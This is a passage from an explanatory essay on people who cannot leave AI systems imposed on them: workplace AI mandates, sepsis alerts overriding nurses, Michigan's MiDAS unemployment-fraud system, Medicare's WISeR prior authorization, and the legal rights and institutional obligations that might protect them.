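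These figures all depend on people admitting to something their employer might punish. Records of what workers typed are better evidence, and one Chinese company has provided them.

### A quota of 200 queries a month

*When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies a medical device maker that built an AI assistant for finding technical documents, customer records and regulations. In the first month, only 14.8% of staff outside production tried it. On March 31, 2025, the company ordered all of them, about 5,000 people, to send at least 200 queries a month. It warned people the first time they fell short and fined repeat offenders 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay.

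The order got people to try the assistant. Another 40% of employees used it for the first time in the next two months. But 12% of all users sent exactly 200 queries, and use surged at the end of each month. Gong and colleagues found that 31% of the queries repeated an earlier one word for word or had nothing to do with work.

In July the company cut the quota to 100. Its branches adopted the change at different times, which let the researchers compare them. Employees with the lower quota sent about 30% fewer queries. Repeated and off-task queries made up roughly 90% of the drop, and useful queries did not clearly decline. Monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7%, perhaps because employees spent less time inventing questions.

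The branches were not a random sample, since local managers decided when to switch, but sales in the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand. The study supports a low quota over a high one. It can't show whether no quota would have been better, because every branch kept one. *The Double-Edged Sword of Mandatory AI Adoption* (Gong, Li and Pu, 2026), an earlier account of the same company, found that salespeople who asked more work-related questions tended to sell more, so the company had some reason to want people to use the assistant.

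### When mandates seem to work

The best evidence for mandates comes from programming. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) accepted per engineer. He and colleagues followed 802 developers there, and by April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44 pull requests a month, up from 21. The share later undone did not rise. The new pull requests were larger than the old ones, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces.

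The order itself seems to have done little. Output barely changed in the month the order came out, rose by about 12% when each developer began using AI, and kept rising as they used it more. He and colleagues estimate that a developer's own use of AI raised output by about half, and that the rest of the doubling came from changes that affected everyone at once. Roughly a fifth of the developers in their main sample never adopted the tools, so the order was more of a shared target than a requirement for each person. The company also paid for unlimited AI use, which few employers do.

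Some of the burden fell on the people who checked the code. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. The rate of reverted changes stayed flat, which is reassuring, but it would not include defects that nobody has found yet.

How managers introduce a tool may matter as much as whether they require it. Stanford HAI's *Want Employees to Embrace AI?* describes the study that the Post cited, in which Karunakaran and two colleagues interviewed 184 employees at three firms and spent nearly two years observing two similar divisions of a law firm. One division's manager presented an AI drafting tool to paralegals as a way to work faster. The other's asked paralegals which tasks bored them and what they would rather do with the time. Paralegals in the latter division used the tool 58% more, but they also got training, mentoring and free time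 to experiment, so the way their manager introduced the tool can't explain the whole difference.

These results give employers a reasonable case for requiring AI tools. People often put off learning something useful, and a push can get them started. Employers also have a right to decide how staff do much of their work, and few people object when a company requires email. But the evidence is strongest when employers apply mild pressure and provide time and money, which is quite different from firing people who decline to use the tools.

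### The freedom to quit

Jia reports that Luo Fuli, who leads Xiaomi's work on large AI models, said team members who had fewer than 100 conversations with AI a day could resign. This is a blunt form of the argument from exit, which holds that someone who dislikes a rule can work elsewhere, and that a company with bad rules will have to pay more or lose staff.

In a well-known 1972 argument, the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz held that an employer has no more power over a worker than a customer has over a grocer, because all either can do is take their business elsewhere. For some workers this is close to the truth. An engineer with three job offers can refuse a bad coding tool, and her manager may well let her, because replacing her would be slow and expensive.

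In *Private Government* (2017), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson replied that an employer governs its workers. It gives them orders and punishes them for disobeying, and most American workers have no say in the orders or who gives them. She compared the freedom to quit with that to emigrate. Italians could leave Italy under Mussolini, but he was still a dictator. Anderson accepted that the chance of losing people may give a ruler a reason for restraint. She thought workers also needed legal limits on employers' power and a voice in how employers use it, since most who quit one employer soon take orders from another.

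Comparing quitting a job to emigrating overstates the hardship for many people, who can change jobs without leaving their home or learning a language. In a response printed in the same book, the economist Tyler Cowen argued that employers compete for staff partly by treating them well. How well the option to quit protects workers therefore depends on what they would lose by leaving and what other jobs are available.

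Losing a job can reduce a worker's earnings for years. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan (1993) found that long-serving Pennsylvania workers who lost their jobs at struggling firms had long-term earnings losses of about 25% a year. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter (2011) estimated that American men who lost steady jobs in mass layoffs lost the equivalent of 1.4 years' earnings over their careers when unemployment was low, and 2.8 years' when it was high. These workers didn't choose to leave, so the figures are a better guide for someone who is fired for refusing to use AI, or who quits without another job. Someone who quits with a job lined up usually loses far less, and may get a raise. In most US states, a person who quits also gets no unemployment benefits unless the state accepts her reason, and disliking the software is unlikely to qualify.

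Quitting becomes less useful as more employers adopt the same requirement. Suppose an accountant would give up $3,000 a year to avoid a certain AI tool, and moving to a firm without it would cost her $6,000 in lost pay. If the new firm never adopts the tool, she recovers her loss in two years. If there is a 50% chance each year that the new firm adopts it, she can expect 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 years without it, so she only breaks even. If the chance is 75%, she can expect 1⅓ years without it, worth $4,000 to her, and is better off staying. In Clark, Golder and Golder's game, *E*, her payoff from leaving, is then below zero, so her employer can ignore her complaints.

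Her employer may also want her to leave. The Post cites a Stanford report in which a third of the organizations surveyed expected AI-related staff cuts in the coming year. A company that plans to cut jobs loses little when reluctant employees leave, and it saves on severance pay.

Most American workers can probably still find an employer that doesn't require AI use, if the low survey figures are right. Programmers have fewer such employers to choose from. More than 70% of developers now use AI daily, according to a 2026 survey that He and colleagues cite, although many do so by choice.

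The same difficulty affects consent. An employee may click "I agree" when a new tool starts recording her work, but European data protection authorities hold that consent at work is rarely valid, because few people can refuse their employer without worrying about the consequences. Dina took a job at Amazon writing code, and she did not agree to fix Kiro's mistakes, which Amazon later made part of her work.

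### Nurses and sepsis alerts

When a nurse quits over a bad AI tool, her patients are still subject to it. They may even be worse off because she is no longer there to complain, just as the railway in Hirschman's example lost the customers most likely to complain when they switched to trucks.

Many American hospitals use software that warns staff when a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2023 The Wall Street Journal reported that an alert flagged a cancer patient under the care of Melissa Beebe, a nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California. She believed the alert was wrong, because the patient's leukemia explained the abnormal blood count. Hospital rules called for a blood test unless a doctor overruled the alert, so she drew the blood, and the test showed no sepsis. The harm was small, but the test exposed a patient with a weak immune system to some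 risk of infection and added to the bill.

The Journal also cited a survey of 1,042 nurses by the union National Nurses United. About a quarter said an algorithm had prompted them to make choices they thought were bad for patients. Of these, 17% could override it themselves, 34% needed permission from a doctor or supervisor, and 31% could not override it. The union campaigns against the technology, and the nurses who responded may share its views, so the figures are only a rough guide to how hospitals work.

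Nurses who override an alert risk discipline if they turn out to be wrong, but they can also be faulted for following the software. The Journal described a nurse on Kaiser Permanente's telephone advice line who followed the program's recommendation for a patient who later died. An arbitrator found that she should have used her own judgment.

Whether nurses should follow alerts depends partly on how good the alerts are, and they vary enormously. Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used sepsis model made by Epic, the largest supplier of hospital records software in the US, on about 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan. Their results work out roughly as follows for every 1,000 stays:

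| | Patient had sepsis | Patient did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model gave an alert | 22 | 158 | 180 |
| Model gave no alert | 44 | 776 | 820 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

Epic's model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and about seven of every eight alerts were false. A nurse who had to act on every alert would have spent much of her time on blood tests for patients who did not have sepsis. Epic has since revised the model.

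Other systems have done better. Roy Adams and colleagues (2022) studied a sepsis alert at five hospitals and found that the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, after adjusting for how sick patients were. However, staff may respond faster to patients who are easier to treat. Sarah Rossetti and colleagues (2025) ran a stronger test by randomly assigning which hospital units got a warning system. Across about 60,000 hospital stays, patients in units with the system had a 36% lower risk of death. The system detected when nurses were checking on a patient and writing notes more often than usual, so it depended on nurses acting on their own worries.

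Patients could therefore die whether a rule let nurses ignore every alert or made them obey every one. None of these studies compared hospitals where nurses could override alerts with hospitals where they could not. Much less is known about AI that writes up patients' charts. Most trials have measured whether it saves doctors time, and few have studied patient outcomes or nurses who have to use it.

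A sensible hospital would let a bedside nurse override an alert if she records her reason, then review both the overrides and the alerts that staff followed. The nurse wouldn't have to choose between her patient and her job, and the hospital would get the complaints it needs to find a bad model. A doctor's approval might still make sense for treatments that nurses can't order themselves.

### The lawsuit over Meta's layoffs

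A worker can refuse a tool, or quit because of it, only if she knows her employer uses it. Twenty-six Meta employees sued the company over layoffs in 2026. They claimed Meta had relied on discriminatory AI tools to choose whom to dismiss, and had targeted them because they had disabilities or had taken medical or family leave.

In July, Judge William Orrick declined to stop Meta from completing the plaintiffs' dismissals. He wrote that the plaintiffs "were not in the rooms where it happened," according to Reuters' *Meta lawsuit highlights issues on discriminatory AI tools* (2026). He was ruling on an urgent request and did not decide whether Meta had discriminated or how it had used AI. Outsiders can't tell whether the employees' claim is right, and the employees were in much the same position.

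If the employees could show that people who had taken leave were twice as likely as their colleagues to lose their jobs, that would be some evidence of discrimination. It would not show whether the cause was an AI ranking, a manager's prejudice or a decision to close certain teams. To find out, the employees would need Meta's records of what the software did and who acted on its output.

Like most American workers, the plaintiffs had also signed agreements to settle disputes through arbitration, a private process with no jury. Companies say that arbitration is faster and cheaper than going to court. But the plaintiffs can't bring a class action, and arbitration is confidential. Christine Webber, a civil rights lawyer, told Reuters that even a worker who proved a system discriminated "left and right" would have no way to tell other employees. Each of them would have to start again without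 that worker's evidence. Reuters cites arbitration and workers' ignorance of how employers use AI as reasons that a widely predicted wave of such lawsuits has not arrived.

### Ways to refuse without quitting

American employers can generally fire someone for refusing to use AI. But federal labor law protects many private-sector employees who complain together about working conditions, so two paralegals who jointly object to a quota may have protection that one objecting alone would lack. A few groups of workers have stronger rights.

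| Protection | Who has it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Writers Guild of America contract, 2023 | American film and television writers | Refusing to use AI for writing |
| Religious accommodation | US employees with a sincere religious objection | Asking for another way to do the job |
| Works councils | Employees of German workplaces that have elected one | Holding up a system that could monitor staff until the council agrees |
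| Platform Work Directive | People in the EU who work through apps, such as couriers and drivers | Learning how automated systems affect them and getting a human to review decisions |

Screenwriters have the clearest right to refuse AI tools. After a 148-day strike in 2023, their guild won a contract that bars studios from requiring writers to use AI, so a writer can refuse and keep her job. Writers may still use AI if the studio consents. Individual writers had little power over the studios, but together they could stop production, which made them harder to ignore.

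The writers' contract still lets a studio give a writer AI-generated material to work from, as long as the studio discloses this. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026) reports something similar among artists without such a contract. One 3D artist who doesn't use image generators still had clients who sent AI images as a starting point. The writers' contract also expired on May 1, 2026, so the guild had to bargain for the protection again, and the protection lasts only while the guild is strong enough to renew it.

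Religious accommodation helps far fewer people, but it doesn't require a union. US employers must accommodate a sincere religious objection unless doing so would substantially burden the business. Beverly Butcher, a coal miner in West Virginia, retired rather than use a hand scanner to clock in, because he associated it with the mark of the beast in the Book of Revelation. The company had let two miners with injured hands type in a number instead. A jury found for Butcher, who won more than half a million dollars, and an appeals court upheld the result in 2017. The courts in effect treated his retirement as forced. The same reasoning could cover a worker with a religious objection to AI, but not a nurse who objects to it because its alerts are wrong.

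In Germany, an employer needs the works council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behavior or performance. If they can't agree, a conciliation board decides. Since 2021, a council that has to assess AI can also bring in an expert at the employer's expense. The 200-query quota in China depended on counting each person's queries, so a German company would probably have had to negotiate it with its works council.

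A German works council's power to veto workplace monitoring has limits. In January 2024 a labor court in Hamburg ruled against a works council that wanted to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT. Employees used it through their own accounts and the company could not see their activity, so the court found no monitoring for the council to veto. Fewer than half of German private-sector employees have a works council. Even where one exists, a majority may accept a tool that some employees hate.

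The EU's Platform Work Directive requires platforms to tell workers about the automated systems that monitor them or make decisions about them. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and a worker who challenges a decision should get a reply within two weeks. EU countries had until December 2, 2026, to put the directive into national law, so it is too early to say what it has achieved. Its rules address the kind of lack of information that hampered the Meta plaintiffs, but they wouldn't cover an office worker at Meta, and they don't let a courier refuse to work under an algorithm. Other EU rules go further on particular uses of AI, including one that bans most emotion recognition at work.

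Workers without any of these rights can still complain, and sometimes it works. After employees told their branches that 200 queries took too much time, the Chinese company cut its quota to 100 without looking at what they had been typing. But headquarters announced the change in a memo that some branches read as optional, and the assistant's screen showed employees how many queries they had sent but not how many they needed. Fifteen branches were still enforcing the old quota in December, five months later.

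## Automated decisions about public benefits in Michigan and Medicare

The Chinese company lowered its quota after employees complained, and anyone who still disliked the assistant could look for another job. But an American claiming unemployment benefits can't get them elsewhere, because only her state pays them. From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan used a computer system called MiDAS to find claimants guilty of fraud, often with no human involved, and later reviews cleared most of the claimants it had found guilty.

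### How MiDAS found fraud

MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, compared what people told the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency with what their employers reported. Employers reported wages quarterly, while people claimed benefits weekly. The agency often divided the quarter's wages by 13 and assumed that a person had earned that much every week.

Suppose a woman earns $1,300 a week for the first five weeks of a quarter, loses her job, and claims $300 a week in unemployment benefits for the other eight. Her wages average $500 a week over the quarter. She truthfully told the state agency that she earned nothing in those eight weeks, but the average makes it look as if she hid $500 a week. This kind of averaging led to 72% of the findings that the agency had reversed by May 2017, according to the State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing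 insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Australia's Robodebt scheme had the same flaw between 2015 and 2019, when it spread welfare recipients' annual income over two-week periods. A federal judge found in 2021 that the Australian government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

A 2019 federal appeals court ruling, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, summarizes the claimants' account of how MiDAS treated people it had flagged. MiDAS posted a multiple-choice questionnaire to the person's online account, asking whether they had intentionally given false information. Many people had found work by then and no longer opened their accounts. If the person did not answer within ten days, MiDAS automatically recorded fraud.

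The agency then demanded the benefits back, with interest and a penalty of up to four times their value. The woman in the example would owe $2,400 in benefits and up to $9,600 in penalties, which the agency could take from her wages and tax refunds. She had 30 days to appeal. But Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found the agency had not given accused people proper notice in 2014, which kept them from appealing in time.

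### Which cases the error rates cover

MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Bridge Michigan reports that about 40,000 people were wrongly flagged. The best-known error rate, 93%, comes from a review of 22,427 cases that the computer had decided alone. A broader review, described in WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017), covered penalties that nobody had appealed.

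| Review | Cases it covered | Fraud findings that were wrong | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| State auditor, February 2016 | Findings that claimants had appealed | 92% | Open Minds |
| Agency, December 2016 | 22,427 findings by the computer alone | 93% | Michigan Public |
| Agency, May 2017 | The first 14,454 of another 28,000 cases | 47.5% | State of Michigan |
| Agency, August 2017 | More than 62,000 penalties that nobody had appealed | 70% | WKAR |

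Of all Michigan's fraud findings, 70% were mistaken, not 93%. According to Robert Charette's 2018 account in IEEE Spectrum, the agency reversed 85% of about 40,000 findings that the computer had made alone. It also reversed 44% of about 22,600 findings that had involved some human work, so having a person involved helped less than one might hope.

### Why claimants could neither leave nor complain in time

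The woman in the example could stop claiming benefits, but the agency would still take the $12,000. Her leaving also wouldn't put pressure on the agency, because it saves money whenever someone stops claiming. In Clark, Golder and Golder's game, a government that gains nothing by keeping a citizen ignores her complaints.

An appeal was her only protection, and the deadline could easily pass before she knew about the accusation. Even with proper notice, she would have needed to show which weeks she had worked. The agency admitted that it often had trouble getting weekly figures from employers during its own review, and a former employee would probably have found it harder.

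People made themselves heard only through organizations. The United Auto Workers union joined several claimants in a federal lawsuit in April 2015, and that August the agency stopped using the computer to decide fraud cases. In 2017 it refunded $20.8 million.

Compensation took much longer. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, a class action that began in 2015, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that people had to notify the state within six months of first losing money or other property. In 2022 the court ruled that they could receive damages, as Michigan Public (2022) reported. The parties announced a $20 million settlement that October, and a judge gave it final approval on January 29, 2024, according to the State of Michigan's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

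Bridge Michigan reports that a little over 3,000 people will share the money, fewer than one in ten of those wrongly flagged. The six-month limit probably explains much of the gap. MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) reports that the judge praised the lawyers for winning full compensation for everyone they could represent "given the limitations set forth" by the Supreme Court.

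Disputes about repayment continued after automatic decisions ended. In 2025 a judge approved a $55 million settlement for more than 23,000 people who had claimed benefits since March 2020, according to the State of Michigan's *Michiganders benefit from UIA reforms inspired by pandemic era lawsuit* (2025).

### What carries over from MiDAS to AI

MiDAS followed rules that people had written and did not learn from data. This made its main error easy to find once anyone looked, because a single formula accounted for most of the reversals. An AI model trained to detect fraud might be more accurate, but its mistakes may have no single cause that a claimant could point to. Unlike MiDAS, a language model could also read a claimant's own explanation of when she had worked.

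Much of the harm came from choices that an agency could repeat with any software. Michigan treated people who didn't respond as guilty, and it sent its questions to accounts that people had stopped using. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but even a low error rate affects many people when an agency checks so many claims. If an agency checked a million honest claims and its model wrongly flagged 1% of them, 10,000 people would have to notice the accusation and answer it in time.

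### How Medicare's WISeR model works

Medicare is the federal health insurance for Americans aged 65 and over and for some younger people with disabilities. Under Original Medicare, which the government runs itself, doctors have rarely needed prior authorization, the insurer's approval before a treatment. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, began a six-year test of more prior authorization in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington.

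The test, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, covers about a dozen kinds of treatment, including steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulators and some surgery on arthritic knees. CMS left out emergency care and most hospital stays. One private company in each state reviews the requests with the help of AI or similar software.

CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025) sets out the process. For example, a doctor in Texas who recommends a steroid injection for a patient's back can ask for approval first or treat the patient and then send in the bill.

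| What the doctor does | What happens next | What the patient risks |
|---|---|---|
| Asks first, and the company approves | Medicare normally pays | Very little |
| Asks first, and the company refuses | He can send the request again as often as he likes, and ask to discuss it with another clinician | A delay |
| Treats her despite a refusal | He warns her in writing that Medicare probably won't pay, and Medicare then denies the claim | Paying for the injection herself unless she wins an appeal |
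| Treats her without asking | The company checks her records before Medicare pays | A denied claim after the treatment |

Software may approve a request alone, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal.

The patient can appeal only after Medicare denies a claim, and no claim exists until she has had the injection. If she can't afford to risk the bill, she has to wait while her doctor tries again. He may have little time for a fourth attempt, since he has other patients and earns nothing extra for it.

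### The government's case for reviewing treatments

Original Medicare pays doctors for each service, so they earn more by providing more. Yaver (2026) makes this argument in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*, although she thinks WISeR delays critical care. CMS cites an estimate that waste makes up a quarter of American health spending. A narrower estimate, more useful here, comes from an official advisory commission, which found that Original Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022.

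Unnecessary treatment also hurts patients. Knee surgery that doesn't help still carries a risk of infection. CMS cites a study estimating that treatment by providers later prosecuted for fraud or abuse contributed to as many as 6,700 early deaths among Medicare patients.

Some of the spending is hard to defend. Medicare spending on skin substitutes, which cover slow-healing wounds, rose from about $250 million in 2019 to more than $10 billion in 2024. They account for most of the spending that WISeR covers, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model*. But CMS sharply cut the price it pays for them starting in January 2026, which leaves less for WISeR to save.

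Prior authorization has worked in Medicare before. CMS reports that after it began requiring approval for a group of outpatient procedures, including eyelid surgery and Botox injections, half-yearly spending on them fell by almost a third, from $51 million in late 2019 to $35 million in late 2023. An evaluation of a similar rule for routine ambulance rides found no rise in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths. These results are good reasons to test prior authorization more widely, but CMS did not pay reviewers in those earlier programs a share of the savings.

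### How the contractors earn money

The contractors that normally process Medicare claims are reimbursed for the cost of their reviews, according to *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) by GAO, Congress's audit office. A WISeR company, by contrast, earns money only when it refuses a request or claim and the refusal stands.

According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, the company earns nothing for approving a request, and its payment for refusing one is based on what Medicare usually spends on the treatment in that region. CMS subtracts a discount for claims it would have denied anyway, gives the company a share of the remainder, and adjusts that share for quality. If the usual spending is $4,000, the discount is 3% and the company's share is 10%, the company earns $388 for a refusal before the quality adjustment.

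CMS has built in several protections. It audits decisions and pays only once per patient for each treatment, however many times the doctor applies. It also takes the money back if an appeal succeeds. But a low quality score reduces a company's payments by only 5% to 10%, according to records that EFF (2026) obtained by suing CMS.

Suppose a company correctly refuses 1,000 requests and could wrongly refuse others. Assume that doctors and patients would get a tenth of the wrong refusals overturned, and that CMS would respond by cutting all the company's payments by 10%. The company would still earn more if it wrongly refused at least 124 requests, because 0.9 × (1,000 + 0.9 × 124) is just over 1,000. This calculation leaves out the cost of handling repeat requests and the risk that CMS will withhold payment or end the contract, which may matter more to the company than its score. It also doesn't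 show that any company has done this. But because the penalty in the formula is weak, CMS has to rely heavily on the threat of withholding payment or ending the contract.

### Results from the first eleven months

WISeR has had a bad start, although much of the trouble seems to have little to do with AI. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes letters in which CMS confronted four of the six contractors between January and March. New Jersey's contractor had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, when it was supposed to decide within three days. Arizona's had sent no decision letters at all. CMS questioned "denial patterns" at Virtix, the contractor in Washington, and complained that some of its letters were blank or incomplete.

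Michigan's claimants lost their chance to appeal because they never saw a notice. A patient whose doctor gets a blank letter has a similar problem, but her doctor knows about the request and can follow up on it.

The New Jersey company took responsibility for its backlog and said it had fixed most of the causes. The Arizona company said its problems were technical and had not affected the medical reviews. The Ohio contractor, Innovaccer, told CMS a month before the launch that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve every request until the software was ready. Ohio's early approvals are therefore not evidence of how well its AI works.

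In Texas, about 62% of requests were approved at first, and the share rose to 84% after a physician reviewed the rest, according to the Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026). So physicians approved about 22 of every 38 requests they reviewed, which suggests that they weren't just signing off on refusals. In the first three months, two contractors refused more than 20,000 requests, and Virtix refused more than it approved. These totals aren't enough to tell whether the refusal rates were too high or doctors were requesting treatments that Medicare shouldn't cover.

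Delays are better documented. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that used to be completed in about two. One request in the records that EFF released went unanswered for 83 days, and Ohio providers told CMS about patients crying in pain while they waited. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports similar complaints from doctors and patients. Hospitals and doctors have income at stake, and the letters that Hanson describes don't show whether anyone permanently lost necessary care.

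The complaints have had some effect. In April, CMS postponed prior authorization for two of the treatments, including deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease. In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal of WISeR. A House committee voted in June to cut off WISeR's funding, but the bill stalled. The temporary law that now funds the government expires on December 11, which gives opponents another chance to cut off the funding.

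### Leaving for Medicare Advantage

A patient who dislikes WISeR can leave it entirely by switching from Original Medicare to Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the coverage. She can switch every fall without giving a reason, and may also get dental care and a yearly limit on her costs.

A patient who switches from Original Medicare to a Medicare Advantage plan probably won't avoid automated review. CMS says that Medicare Advantage plans require prior authorization for more services than Original Medicare does, and that they already use AI to help with those decisions. CMS cites a 2025 survey of health insurers in 16 states in which 92% used AI or machine learning, planned to, or were exploring it. KFF, a health policy research group, counted nearly 50 million prior authorization decisions by Medicare Advantage insurers in 2023, or 1.8 for each person enrolled. Original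 Medicare made about one for every hundred people that year.

The patient might do better on any single request, since the Medicare Policy Initiative notes that Medicare Advantage plans often approve more than 90%, though many requests are for routine services that doctors seldom have reason to get wrong. A 2024 Senate investigation found that UnitedHealthcare, the largest of these insurers, increased its refusal rate for care after a hospital stay from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while it was automating parts of its reviews. The timing doesn't prove that automation caused the rise. Since 2024, CMS has required these plans to consider each patient's circumstances and not to refuse care based on an algorithm's output alone.

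Returning to Original Medicare can be harder than leaving it. Many people in Original Medicare buy Medigap insurance to cover costs that Medicare doesn't pay. If a patient returns after more than a year, Medigap insurers in all six WISeR states can generally turn her down or charge her more because of her health. A patient who left over one delayed injection could be unable to afford to return if she later develops cancer.

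### Rights that governments offer in place of exit

The US government briefly required federal agencies to offer people something close to exit from AI itself. In March 2024 the White House budget office issued a memo, M-24-10, covering AI that affects people's rights, including decisions about federal benefits. Where practicable, agencies had to let people opt out and have a person handle their case instead. An agency could waive this requirement if the human alternative would be less fair or would cause the agency undue hardship.

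M-25-21 replaced the memo in April 2025 and dropped the opt-out. It tells agencies to give people affected by "high-impact" AI timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate. Unlike a patient who opts out of an automated decision, a patient who appeals is asking the agency to change one it has already made, often after weeks of waiting. There is still a reasonable argument for dropping the opt-out, because an agency that runs two systems for the same decision spends more and may treat similar people differently.

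In European law, Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that national law authorizes with suitable safeguards. The last exception matters most for public benefits, because an agency can usually ask lawmakers to authorize its system.

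| Rule | Refusing an automated decision | Human review | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-24-10 (March 2024 to April 2025) | Opt-out to a human alternative where practicable, unless waived | Yes, where practicable | Notice when AI meaningfully influenced a decision against the person |
| M-25-21 (from April 2025) | No requirement | Timely review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate | No separate requirement |
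| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, for decisions made solely by automated means, with exceptions | Yes, under the exceptions for contracts and consent; otherwise national law sets the safeguards | Information about the logic involved, under other articles |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | No | No | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision |

The word "solely" could leave Article 22 with little force, because an agency might avoid it by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The EU's highest court narrowed this loophole on December 7, 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman wanted to know how SCHUFA had scored her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

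If WISeR operated in Europe, its lawfulness might therefore depend on how much its clinicians rely on their own judgment. Human review can be cursory. In 2023 ProPublica reported that, over two months, doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims that software had flagged, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna said the system only sped up payment for routine tests. The Texas figures suggest that WISeR's physicians take more care, at least there.

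Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation when an agency relies on a high-risk AI system, including one that decides who gets public benefits. A patient who knows why the decision went against her can write a better appeal. The right was due to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for these high-risk systems to as late as December 2027, which could delay it.

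Several of these rules would not have applied to MiDAS. Both American memos exclude software that only follows rules written by people, and the AI Act's preamble does much the same. The memos also don't bind state agencies. Article 22 of the GDPR would have covered MiDAS, because it applies to any decision made solely by automated means, however simple the software.

### How many people appeal and how many win

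All of these rights except the opt-out depend on people using them after a decision has gone against them. Few do.

| Decisions | Share that people appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan fraud findings, 2013–15 | Unknown | 92% |
| Medicare Advantage refusals of care or payment, 2014–16 | 1% | 75% |
| Medicare Advantage prior authorization refusals, 2023 | 11.7% | 81.7% |
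| WISeR refusals, 2026 | Not published | Not published |

The figures for 2014–16 come from the inspector general of the US health department, and those for 2023 from KFF. House Democrats quoted the 75% figure when they asked CMS for WISeR's results, according to Becker's *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot*. They also complained that CMS had released no comprehensive data. The Office of Rep. Suzan DelBene (2026) published a letter in June asking for the appeal rate in each state.

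The four-in-five success rate of Medicare Advantage appeals overstates how many refusals are wrong. People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, and many win because their doctor sends a document that was missing the first time. The inspector general checked a sample of prior authorization refusals from 2019 and found that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. At that rate, about 400,000 requests that met the rules would have been refused in 2023.

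Patients appealed 117 of every 1,000 refusals in 2023 and won about 96 of those appeals. In the other 883 cases, some patients surely agreed with the refusal or found another treatment, and some were too ill to appeal. An insurer that counts only appeals can't tell these groups apart. Michigan found 44,000 mistakes by reviewing cases that nobody had appealed.

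## What designers and institutions owe people who cannot leave

Michigan's review showed that an institution can protect people who neither leave nor complain. Institutions can owe these people five kinds of obligation, listed here from lightest to strictest, and many laws combine several of them.

| Obligation | Who mainly bears it | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Restore exit | The provider of the AI | Someone else holds the switch, or leaving brings no relief |
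| Offer a human alternative of equal quality | The institution that uses the AI | The human service becomes slow or unskilled |
| Give voice force | The institution, using the provider's records | Few people complain, or nobody enforces the result |
| Guarantee tested safety to everyone | The provider and the institution, under a regulator | Tests miss the harm, or breaking the rule is cheaper than obeying it |
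| Prohibit the use | Anyone who sells or uses the system | People evade the ban, or it blocks something useful |

The stricter obligations take options away from more people, which is a reason to use them only where the lighter ones leave people unprotected.

### Restoring exit

An off switch lets people leave an AI system if they can find the switch easily, keep the rest of the product, pay no more than before and trust the AI to stay off after an update. Firefox's switch comes close to meeting these conditions. Apple's updates turned AI features back on for some people who had refused them, and Microsoft allegedly showed its cheaper plan without Copilot only to subscribers who had started to cancel. If the AI is an agent, the switch also has to cut off the agent's access to the user's mail and accounts. Portability laws apply the same idea to people who want to move to a rival.

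The provider has to do most of the work, because nobody else can cleanly separate the AI from the product. A large customer can demand that separation in a contract, as a school district might demand a search page that shows only links. An institution that chooses a product for other people also has to let them turn the AI off without penalty. An employer fails to do this if it makes Copilot optional but marks down everyone who turns it off.

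An off switch does little for an affected person who doesn't control it. A links-only setting would let a school district refuse AI summaries, but it would give a pupil who disagreed no more say than before. A man whose colleague records him with an AI notetaker has no off switch.

### A human alternative of equal quality

Someone claiming unemployment benefits can't leave the state agency, but the agency could let her opt out of its software and have a person decide her case. That person would need the same power as the software to approve the claim, and the claimant shouldn't have to wait much longer or face more mistakes. An office that opens two mornings a week, where a clerk reads out the computer's answer, would not meet these conditions.

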